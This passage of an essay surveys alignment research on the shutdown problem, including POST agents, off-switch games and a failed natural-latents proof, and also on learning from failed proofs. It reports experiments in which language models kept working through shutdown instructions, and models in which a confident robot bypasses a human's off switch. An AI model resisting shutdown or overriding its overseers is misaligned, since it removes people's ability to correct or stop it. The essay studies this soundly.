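But his agents should do better with the construction machinery. A utility-indifferent agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Under some further conditions, a POST agent behaves as if somebody might press it, but with a probability the agent can't change. So if it wants to avoid damage in short runs as well as long ones, it has a reason to choose software that stops the machines.

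### What the proposal costs

A neutral agent can be reckless because it doesn't care about the odds of being shut down. Suppose it can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it is still on afterwards. Stealing raises the chance that it is shut down before making the $100 from 1% to 99%. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it more money both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it stays on ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the agent's developers can at least switch it off and retrain it to care about the law.

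The problem of managing the news also returns. A neutral agent might build a robot that will prevent shutdown if a coin lands the right way. Thornley answers that such commitments take resources. In his example, the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on developers keeping the resource requirement high.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal gives up too much performance. He imagines someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent passes up the chance to do more good by staying on longer, however much good it could do.

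Thornley had considered a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather have kept the money, but refusing to pay would be foolish. He points out that refusing is foolish only because you prefer an intact windscreen, whereas the POST agent has no preference between long and short runs. That answers the charge that the agent is reasoning badly, but Thorstad is still right that its users may lose something they value.

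Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method for POST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried it on neural networks that collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agent gets less reward for repeating a run length, and it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is therefore to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

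On 200 grids not used in training, two versions of the agent collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the lengths they chose. These scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of ordinary agents trained with the same algorithms. The two versions scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

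But "usefulness" here ignores the coins that an agent misses by choosing a short run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that an agent that maximised its total coins would have to prefer longer runs, the preference they are trying to avoid. Thorstad shows that the loss has no upper limit, because a neutral agent keeps choosing at random no matter how many coins a longer run offers.

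Whether this trade-off is worth accepting depends partly on how much agents would resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the theorems don't show that agents would resist in the cases that matter most. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to stop, because the request suggests that something is wrong, or because the agent cares about doing what people ask. An agent with the second motive violates the premise about not minding tampering.

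He also finds the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models, and the three most capable kept working through a shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind ran a follow-up in which three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply.

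Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorems don't by themselves predict a catastrophe. But Thorstad's reply works best for agents that already care what people want, and researchers studied shutdown separately because developers might fail to build such agents.

### Deference that comes from uncertainty

Thorstad's point about requests has a mathematical version. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

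Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the plan's value will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot waits. It would also sacrifice up to 4 in expected value to repair a broken off switch, because the switch lets it use what the person knows, whereas a utility-indifferent agent wouldn't sacrifice even 0.1.

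The person doesn't have to be perfect. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 has nothing to learn by waiting, so even a 5% chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference whenever the person is boundedly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with Thornley's by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

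Soares and colleagues had already explained why uncertainty may not be enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about the mistaken instruction to maximise their satisfaction.

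The calculation with the robot also assumes that the person knows whether the plan is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets each side know things the other doesn't. Suppose a plan is worth 4 if a safety test succeeded and −10 if it failed, and both results are equally likely. A person who hasn't seen the result expects the plan to be worth −3 and sensibly switches the robot off. If the robot hasn't seen the result either, it has no reason to object. But if the robot alone knows that the test succeeded, waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 4, so it bypasses the person, even though the person has made no mistake and they share the same interests. Showing the person the test result would make waiting safe again.

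## A published proof that failed in 2025: natural latents

A robot can defer to people's wishes only if it understands what the wishes are about. If someone asks it to look after the trees in a park, something in its model of the world has to match the word "tree". Christiano's stories of failure included an AI whose concepts are alien to people. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have been trying to prove under what conditions two minds must share a concept. In August 2025 they published a proof they expected to build much of their later work on. That October, two researchers who had been working through it for practice showed them that one step was wrong.

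### Concepts that translate

Suppose someone secretly chooses red or black, then draws one card of that colour from each of two packs. You see the cards but not the choice. The chosen colour is a latent variable, a variable that helps explain observations but isn't directly observed. Once you know the colour, you can learn nothing more about one card from the other, a condition called mediation. You can also work out the colour from either card alone, which is called redundancy.

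A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study these variables in *Natural Latents*, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas. You can estimate the temperature well from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

Most variables meet one condition at best. "The colour and number of the first card" mediates, but the number can't be read off the second card. A variable that is always 0 can be read off either card, but it doesn't explain why their colours match.

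Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two cards but explain them with different latent variables, each of which mediates. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can guarantee this only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use the first card as his variable, since it trivially mediates, so Alice's must be recoverable from that card. He could also use the second card, so hers must be recoverable from that too. Conversely, anything that can be recovered from each card alone is information the cards share, and Bob's variable contains all of that shared information.

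The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the cards. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by the same two researchers, showed that even a very small disagreement about predictions can leave two minds with quite different natural latents.

### Getting rid of the noise

Real concepts meet the two conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra cost of predicting with a distribution Q when the truth is P:

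D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

If a coin is fair and a model assigns heads a probability of 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the coin comes up heads 10% of the time and the model assigns heads a probability of 0.5, the divergence changes to about 0.37.

A weaker version of redundancy requires only that once Alice has seen one card, she learns nothing more about her variable from the other. If her variable is the colour of the cards plus the result of a private coin toss, it meets this version even though neither card reveals the toss. A variable that mediates is a *stochastic* natural latent if it meets the weaker version, and a *deterministic* one if each observation fully determines it. Alice can turn her stochastic latent into a deterministic one by dropping the toss from her variable.

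Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one also exists whose errors are at most a fixed multiple of those. In April 2025 they offered a prize for a proof, in *$500 Bounty Problem*, and in August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They expected nearly all their next work on natural latents to depend on this result.

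The proof changes the stochastic latent Λ in stages, starting with resampling. Given observations X₁ and X₂, this stage replaces Λ with Λ′, drawn at random from P[Λ | X₂]. Because the draw doesn't use X₁, one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. The other should hold approximately, since X₁ and X₂ carry nearly the same information about Λ and it shouldn't matter much which of them is used for the draw.

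A separate post by the pair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was supposed to prove this. It assumes that both redundancy errors are at most ε:

ε ≥ D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ | X₂]),

ε ≥ D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ | X₁]).

It concludes that after resampling, the remaining error is at most nine times as large:

9ε ≥ D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ′] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ′ | X₁]).

### The proof in three steps

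The first step makes all the errors small. Let Γ equal Λ with probability s, and otherwise be a fixed symbol that carries no information. Every error for Γ is s times the error for Λ. The errors in any counterexample to the theorem could therefore be made arbitrarily small without changing their ratio, so it would be enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.

The second step replaces KL divergence with something easier to handle. When P and Q are nearly equal,

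D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance between the points with coordinates √P(x) and √Q(x). For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.51, both sides are about 0.00020.

The third step bounds the distance from P[Λ | X₂] to P[Λ′ | X₁] by following a path through P[Λ | X₁, X₂] and then P[Λ | X₁]. The assumptions limit the average length of each of the first two segments to √(ε/2). The last segment has the same limit because its endpoints are averages of the first segment's endpoints, and averaging can't move distributions further apart. The whole path is therefore at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

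Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case and found an error of about 8ε. They thought a shorter route could lower the bound to 4ε.

### Small differences between small numbers

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood took up the proof as a Dovetail project. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* says they wanted practice with this sort of argument and hoped to improve the bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

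The formula in the second step leaves out third-order and higher terms. These are negligible only if the difference between √P(x) and √Q(x) is small compared with √P(x) itself. If the two probabilities are sa and sb, the relevant quantity is

(√(sb) − √(sa)) / √(sa) = (√b − √a) / √a,

and s has cancelled out. The first step shrinks the probabilities along with their differences, so it does nothing to make the approximation better.

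One of the proof's authors at first doubted that this was fatal, because the third-order term is multiplied by P(x) and so does go to zero. It does, but the second-order term goes to zero just as fast. Take an event to which P gives four times the probability that Q does:

| Probability under P | Probability under Q | KL divergence | Twice the squared Hellinger distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
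| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.311 | 0.261 | 1.19 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0259 | 0.0205 | 1.27 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00255 | 0.00200 | 1.27 |

The ratio should approach 1 but settles at 1.27. If P makes the rare event a million times as likely as Q does, it settles at about 6.4, and the ratio has no upper limit in more extreme cases.

The hidden lemma is that Q(x)/P(x) is close to 1 for every outcome x. The proof correctly argues that small KL divergence makes √P and √Q close, but two tiny numbers can be very close while one is a million times the other. The mistake is much like Cauchy's. For any fixed P, the approximation becomes arbitrarily good as Q approaches P, but how close Q must be depends on P, and the first step keeps changing P.

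It also resembles Kempe's double swap, because each step is fine by itself. Before the flaw came out, a reader suspicious of the scaling step commented beneath *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that it "feels like magic" and asked where it came from. The reply was that the authors had first worked out the geometry for small errors as a warm-up, then found the scaling trick while looking for ways to transform one latent variable into another, and combined the two.

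### A counterexample with two sensors

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above 10, but the theorem allows at most 9. A simpler case shows how the ratio can exceed the theorem's limit.

Suppose a machine develops a fault with a small probability p. Sensor 2 detects every fault, sensor 1 detects a random half of them, and neither gives false alarms. Let Λ be 1 if sensor 1 goes off and 0 otherwise. Sensor 1 determines Λ, so one redundancy error is 0. Sensor 2 determines Λ when there is no fault but leaves it 50–50 when there is one, so the other error is p ln 2, or about 0.69p.

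Now resample from sensor 2. When it goes off, a fair coin decides whether Λ′ is 1 or 0, and otherwise Λ′ is 0. With probability p/4 there is a fault, sensor 1 misses it, and Λ′ is 1 anyway. With the original Λ, this combination was impossible. Someone who sees sensor 2 gives Λ′ = 1 a probability of ½ in this case, but someone who sees only that sensor 1 is silent gives it about p/4. KL divergence contains the logarithm of the ratio between these numbers, which grows without limit as p shrinks. The error after resampling comes to about

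(p/4)(1 + ln(1/p)).

| Probability of a fault | Error after resampling ÷ larger error before |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 5.3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10.3 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | 20.3 |

The theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but replacing the zeros here with small enough positive numbers barely changes the ratios, so no fixed number can replace the 9.

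The sensors are a global counterexample to the resampling theorem but only a local one to the larger conjecture. A good deterministic natural latent exists, though resampling is a bad way to find it. The original Λ is a function of sensor 1, can nearly always be determined from sensor 2, and mediates perfectly between them.

### Two weeks of repairs

Neither team believed the counterexamples at first. In the discussion beneath the post, one of the original authors wrote that they had found similar cases in their own searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had attributed them to numerical error. One of the pair from Dovetail had also been "totally convinced" that the cause was numerical error and spent a full day looking for the bug.

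The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to 1, and a strengthened version of the counterexample used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. Gillen and Harwood had to switch to software that works to any number of digits, found a bug in it, and switched again. They had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step, but they looked into the violation because they wanted numerical evidence for a tighter bound before trying to improve the proof. Rounding doesn't explain everything the original search missed, though. The search had suggested a factor of only about 1 if mediation errors also counted towards the total, but the sensors, which have no mediation error, reach a factor of 2 with one fault in 100.

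Wentworth and Lorell posted updates as they worked. They first simplified the counterexample until a short formula showed that the ratio could grow without limit. At that point they thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The two teams soon had a case where the ratio was unbounded even with mediation errors included, which ruled out a looser version of the theorem.

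The authors then asked whether KL divergence was the right measure. One idea was to count only errors in predicting the observations and ignore the latent variable. A reader pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, and the authors agreed. But the attempt led them to write down what they needed from a measure. It should obey the triangle inequality, so that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Imposing one of the conditions on two distributions should never push them further apart. The measure should also match KL divergence for the distribution they started from.

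They also proposed a replacement conjecture, roughly that imposing several conditions one after another costs at most a fixed multiple of the separate costs added together. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically. The version for the two redundancy conditions survived, and the authors proved it after an evening's exchange with a language model. Let Q be the distribution in which Λ is redrawn from X₁ and S the one in which it is redrawn from X₂. If R is the result of doing first one and then the other, then

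D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

This holds for KL divergence, even though the resampling theorem does not, because the average here is over the original distribution P. In the sensor example, the troublesome combination has probability 0 under P, so it adds nothing to the average.

The flaw did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, because its proof doesn't use resampling. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the central step again in a few lines. If one variable mediates between two observations and another can nearly be recovered from each of them, the first variable determines the second with an error of at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. *Natural Latents* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up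 more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits.

### The same theorem with a different measure

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

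The midpoint gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2. An outcome that is nearly impossible under one distribution can no longer dominate the total.

Unlike KL divergence, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance and obeys the triangle inequality. For coins that come up heads with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.51 from the first to the second and 0.14 from the second to the third, but 1.61 from the first to the third, which is more than the sum of the other two (0.65). The corresponding Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.32, 0.15 and 0.44, and the third is less than the sum of the other two (0.47).

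Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors in redrawing Λ from X₁ and from X₂, and ε_med the mediation error, all in the new measure. Lorell's theorem is that if one resamples Λ from X₁, the first error becomes 0, the second is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². A simpler and looser statement is that every error is at most

5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

The proof for the second error also adds up three distances. With P, Q, S and R as before, the error is the squared distance from Q to R. The distance from Q to P is √ε₁, and the distance from P to S is √ε₂. The distance from S to R is at most √ε₁, because S and R come from applying the same averaging to P and Q. If both redundancy errors are ε, the distance from Q to R is at most 3√ε, and squaring this gives the 9ε of the failed theorem.

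So the geometric part of the first proof correctly established a theorem about squared Hellinger distance. The mistake was in translating that result back into KL divergence. In the sensor example, the Jensen–Shannon error is about 0.216p before resampling and 0.195p afterwards, however small p is.

Lemma-incorporation would have been another way to repair the theorem. The theorem would hold if it required the ratio between the probabilities it compares to stay below some limit, but its bound would then include a factor that depends on that limit. Such a bound gets worse as events get rarer, so it is less useful to people who want a single factor that works for every distribution.

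### A principled measure or a convenient one

Lorell wasn't sure that the change of measure was legitimate. He wrote that Jensen–Shannon divergence "looks somewhat ad-hoc" compared with KL divergence, and that he and Wentworth didn't know whether to switch everything over to it. But he did interpret Jensen–Shannon divergence as the amount of information one sample gives about whether it came from P or Q, when a fair coin toss decides which distribution to sample.

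Readers disagreed about whether KL divergence was the right tool. One argued that it measures the inefficiency of modelling a true distribution with a false one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric probably wants something else. Another replied that this inefficiency is what matters for natural latents, because minds should prefer concepts that let them predict and compress the world efficiently. A third suggested that the first theorem failed because its assumptions average errors over the original distribution while its conclusion averages them over the resampled one, which may give much more weight to the bad cases, as happens with the sensors.

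The new measure is proof-generated in Werndl's sense, because the proof needs the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy. Whether it is also the right measure depends on what the original question was. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a sensible measure of how often Alice and Bob would notice a difference between two models. A small value is less reassuring if the question is how badly a mind would predict after swapping one concept for another, because the mind could still treat a rare fault as impossible, which would make the KL divergence infinite. Much of the worry in alignment is about rare, disastrous events, so there was good reason to keep trying to prove the larger conjecture with KL divergence. One of the pair who found the flaw also said they liked the errors in their existing form.

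### What happened to the larger conjecture

Harwood and Gillen kept working on it part-time. For two observations with two possible values each, the best deterministic latent they found never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the ratio in the worst reliable cases was around 1.79. They came close to a proof for when both observations are 50–50, but had no good idea how to prove the general case.

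One of their attempts began with latents that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that X and Y share, I(X; Y). A copy of X mediates perfectly and has an error of H(X | Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A copy of Y has an error of H(Y | X). The best of the three therefore has an error of

min(I(X; Y), H(X | Y), H(Y | X)).

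If every stochastic latent had at least some fixed fraction of this error, the conjecture would follow. A reader found a case where this bound fails. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, but all three quantities in the formula are k bits. This refutes the method but not the conjecture, because the latent is deterministic.

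The conjecture turned out to be true, with error measured by KL divergence. Lorell (2026) announced a proof in *Redux* on 11 August, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, confirmed that the proof also covers that version. Within weeks, others had extended the result to more than two observations and lowered the factor for two to 698 and then to 96.

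A reader's construction, also in Lean, gave a lower limit of 1.948 for the constant, above the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found in their searches. Lorell expects the true value to be near 2, and the others hope that a proof with a constant close to that will explain more than one with 1,771.

So the 80% estimate was too pessimistic about the conjecture, though the resampling theorem remains false for KL divergence. It is still unclear why the conjecture was so hard to prove. One reader asked whether a missing intermediate theory would make the proof short, or whether the conjecture is unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped a simpler proof would help.

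A failed attempt to strengthen the theorem gives a small clue. A reader disliked that the theorem adds the three errors, and wanted a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and whose redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent can reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise stay blank, which lowers the mediation error by 1% and adds about 0.005 bits of redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only 1% of the time. If it is always blank, it doesn't lower the mediation error at all, and any other choice has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. Adding the errors avoids the problem because the blank latent's total is less than 1% higher than the stochastic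 latent's.

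## Whether people learn from failed attempts, and what AI provers change

Gillen and Harwood took up the resampling proof for practice and ended up refuting the theorem, which must have taught them a good deal. But a few such cases can't show that people generally learn from failed proofs, because people rarely write up the failed attempts that taught them nothing. Education researchers have tested the idea on school pupils and undergraduates, and some have recorded mathematicians at work. Junior alignment theorists differ somewhat from all these groups, and they may now also be able to get a missing lemma from an AI system within an hour.

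### Trying first, hearing the explanation second

Teachers usually explain a new idea and then set problems on it. In a method called productive failure, students first try a problem they lack the concepts to solve, and the teacher then explains those concepts by building on their attempts.

For example, students might look for a number that measures how consistent a basketball player is. If one player scores 10, 10, 20 and 20 points in four games and another scores 10, 15, 15 and 20, a student might propose the gap between the best and worst scores. That gap is 10 for both players, although the second player's scores are closer overall to the average of 15. Seeing this proposal fail gives the student a reason to care that the standard deviation uses every score. The standard deviation is 5 for the first player and about 3.5 for the second.

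In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between students who tried problems first and students who heard the explanation first. Those who tried first understood the concepts better and applied them better to new situations. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51, so the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of those who heard the explanation first. The order made almost no difference to how well students carried out standard procedures (−0.03).

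These students all got an explanation too, so failure alone may not have taught them anything. The advantage of trying first was larger when the teacher built the explanation on the students' own attempts. A fellow who fails alone for six weeks and then changes topic gets no explanation of what the attempt got wrong.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. In 81 of the comparisons, the groups differed only in the order of the two activities. The other 85 compared whole classes, which could also differ in their teachers or in how much help they got. Sinha and Kapur scored each comparison on seven recommended features of productive failure. The whole-class comparisons averaged 77%, against 32% for the others, so it is hard to separate the benefit of those features from the effects of other differences between the classes. Sinha and Kapur also report an estimate of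 0.87 after adjusting for unpublished results, but their adjustment method uses only statistically significant findings, so 0.36 seems the safer estimate.

Researchers who study cognitive load, the demands a task makes on working memory, have long objected to having students try problems before the explanation. They argue that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and that a beginner who searches blindly for a solution uses that capacity on the search and would do better to study worked examples first. Some of Sinha and Kapur's own results support this. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when the explanation came first, and so did students learning general skills such as how to run a fair experiment. Ashman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that trying first also loses its advantage as the material gets more complex.

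Alignment theory is complex enough that a newcomer who meets Löb's theorem, a proof checker and a self-rewriting agent all at once will probably learn more if a mentor explains the theorem first. But the case for explaining first is weaker once the newcomer starts research, because nobody has a worked example of an unsolved problem.

University students are a closer match for alignment fellows than schoolchildren. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich about the meta-analysis, describes a university course in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. Historically, 55% of students passed the course. About 60% of students tried the problems, and their success rate was 20% higher. But students chose whether to attempt the problems, and those who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better anyway.

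In all these studies, the teachers knew the right concept and picked problems on which students would fail in a useful way. A mentor in alignment theory may not know the right concept either, and can't plan how the mentee will fail.

### Two people stuck on one theorem

*On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving* (Savic, 2015) compares a topologist with a graduate student who had worked on the same theorem. Both were part of a larger study in which nine mathematicians and five graduate students worked alone for as long as they liked, using pens that recorded their writing and speech.

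The theorem is about semigroups, which are sets with a multiplication that satisfies (ab)c = a(bc). A group is a semigroup that has an identity, an element e such that ae = ea = a for every a, and in which every element has an inverse that multiplies with it to give e. An ideal is a non-empty subset of a semigroup that contains the product, in either order, of any of its elements and any element of the semigroup. For example, the positive whole numbers form a semigroup under multiplication, and the even numbers are an ideal because an even number times any whole number is even. According to the theorem, a semigroup S is a group if ab always equals ba and S has no ideal except itself.

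The topologist, Dr G, wrote the theorem down, took a break of about an hour and came back with a good idea from a cold walk in the fog. For any element g, the products of g with everything in S form an ideal, gS. The only ideal is S, so gS = S. He began to write that g therefore has an inverse, with

gg⁻¹ =

and stopped. After 32 seconds he crossed out the whole proof and noted, "First need an identity, not given."

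Dr G had found the right gap, but a lemma could fill it, since the conditions he already had imply that S has an identity. Because gS contains g, some element e satisfies ge = g. Any element t equals gu for some u, so te = gue = geu = gu = t, and e is an identity. Because gS also contains e, g has an inverse. A hasty mentor might have mistaken the gap for a hidden assumption and told him to add "S has an identity" to the theorem. Dr G went on to ask why a lack of smaller ideals should force an identity to exist, and wondered whether he could construct a counterexample.

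The graduate student, L, assumed there was no identity and looked for a contradiction. L kept this plan for most of the 41 minutes spent on the proof, correcting notation and details, and never questioned whether the theorem was true. Savic suspects the topologist had learned to ask that question by adjusting his own theorems after failing to prove them.

If that is right, reading one's own failed proof is a skill people learn through research, and a mentor could teach it. But this compares only two people, whom Savic chose partly because their work was easy to analyse. Dr G talked while he worked, and L was one of only two graduate students who attempted the theorem. Six of the nine mathematicians got stuck on it. L resembles a junior alignment theorist fairly closely, except that semigroups have an agreed definition and concepts in alignment often do not.

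Dr G's walk may also have mattered, and Savic would include breaks in the standard account of how people solve problems. Shaw (2020), in *Creative Problem-Solving in Mathematics*, notes that creativity researchers often borrow anecdotes from mathematicians but do most of their work in laboratories, where an hour's walk is rarely possible.

Sean Larsen and Michelle Zandieh's *Proofs and refutations in the undergraduate mathematics classroom* (2008) describes an episode in an abstract algebra class in which students, with guidance, reinvented some mathematics in ways that closely paralleled Lakatos's methods. A class like this might conjecture that a subset of a group is itself a group if combining any two of its members always gives another member. The positive whole numbers under addition are a counterexample, because they include neither 0 nor any negative numbers. The counterexample suggests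 requiring the group to be finite. The conjecture then holds for any non-empty subset, and a proof can use the fact that combining an element with itself enough times always gives the identity.

One classroom episode shows that undergraduates can work this way, but not that they learn more from it than from a good lecture.

Professional mathematicians also make mistakes in front of each other. Martin and Pease sampled discussions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Somebody acknowledged an error in 37% of them, and 90% of the questions got a full or partial answer, so at least 27% of the discussions had both an acknowledged error and an answer. These exchanges resemble the two weeks of repairs to the theory of natural latents. They suggest that errors do little harm when other people are there to correct them, but not that the errors helped anyone learn.

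### Whether two mentors would agree

A mentor who reads a failed proof has to judge which steps need more support, and mathematicians don't always agree on that. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after seeing a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

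Another survey suggests that the disagreement has limits. Weber (2015), in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, showed four arguments to 108 mathematicians and told them to assume every statement and calculation was correct, so that they would judge only the type of reasoning. They agreed to a remarkable extent about a typical proof, and they also agreed about a student's argument that every odd number has an odd square because 1, 9 and 25 are odd. They disagreed about arguments with only some of the usual features of a proof. As an example of an unusual proof, Weber gives a published one that uses a command to a computer algebra program to establish a formula for π.

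Two mentors will therefore probably agree about an obvious gap in a proof. They may disagree about a step that is normal in one subject and suspicious in another, and such steps are likely to come up in alignment theory because it borrows from logic, probability theory and economics. Neither survey had participants explain why a proof had failed. Explaining a failure is harder than deciding whether a proof is valid, so people may well agree less about it.

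Mentors can rely less on their own standards by looking for a counterexample. People can hear an objection to an argument and still accept the argument, but a counterexample that comes down to 1/4 being smaller than 1/2 is hard to dispute.

### Asking a machine about the stuck line

AI systems can now prove many of the lemmas that junior researchers get stuck on. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. The second batch had ten problems, and the organisers gave them to four AI systems, using models publicly available by 28 May 2026. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars, much less than a month of a fellow's time.

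Suppose a stuck mentee asks such a system to prove or refute the line. If it finds a proof, the line needs no new condition, and the mentee was missing a technique or a fact, as Dr G was. If it finds a counterexample, the mentee can stop trying to prove the line and ask the system to prove or refute the original claim instead. The student who tried to prove x² + 1 ≥ x by way of x² ≥ x would get a counterexample to x² ≥ x and a proof of x² + 1 ≥ x.

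Sometimes the system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, which is harder to interpret. If half of 100 lemmas are true, and the system proves 80% of the true ones but refutes only 60% of the false ones, it leaves 10 true lemmas and 20 false ones unresolved. An unresolved lemma therefore has a one-in-three chance of being true. If the system were equally good at proving and refuting, its failure would give the mentor no information about whether the lemma was true.

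AI provers also make it practical to test every condition in a theorem. The mentee deletes one condition at a time and asks the prover for a proof or a counterexample. If the mentee deleted the condition that outcomes depend on the paperclip machine's goal only through its actions, the prover might come up with the generous neighbour counterexample by itself.

But a mentee can delete only conditions that somebody has written down. The usual notation for expected utility already assumes the condition about the paperclip machine, so a prover would have confirmed that theorem without getting stuck on a line the mentor could ask about. It would also accept the one-line proof that a parked delivery robot has a goal. The case for using provers is therefore strongest when a conjecture is false, a condition is missing or a method is weak, because a proof can't show that a definition captures the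 idea the theorist started with.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. They class proving a mathematical result as crisp. The survey of calculus proofs suggests that experts do not reliably agree about proofs on paper, but a computer-checked proof fits the description well. Deciding what a result implies about the safety of a real system is fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on many fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed.

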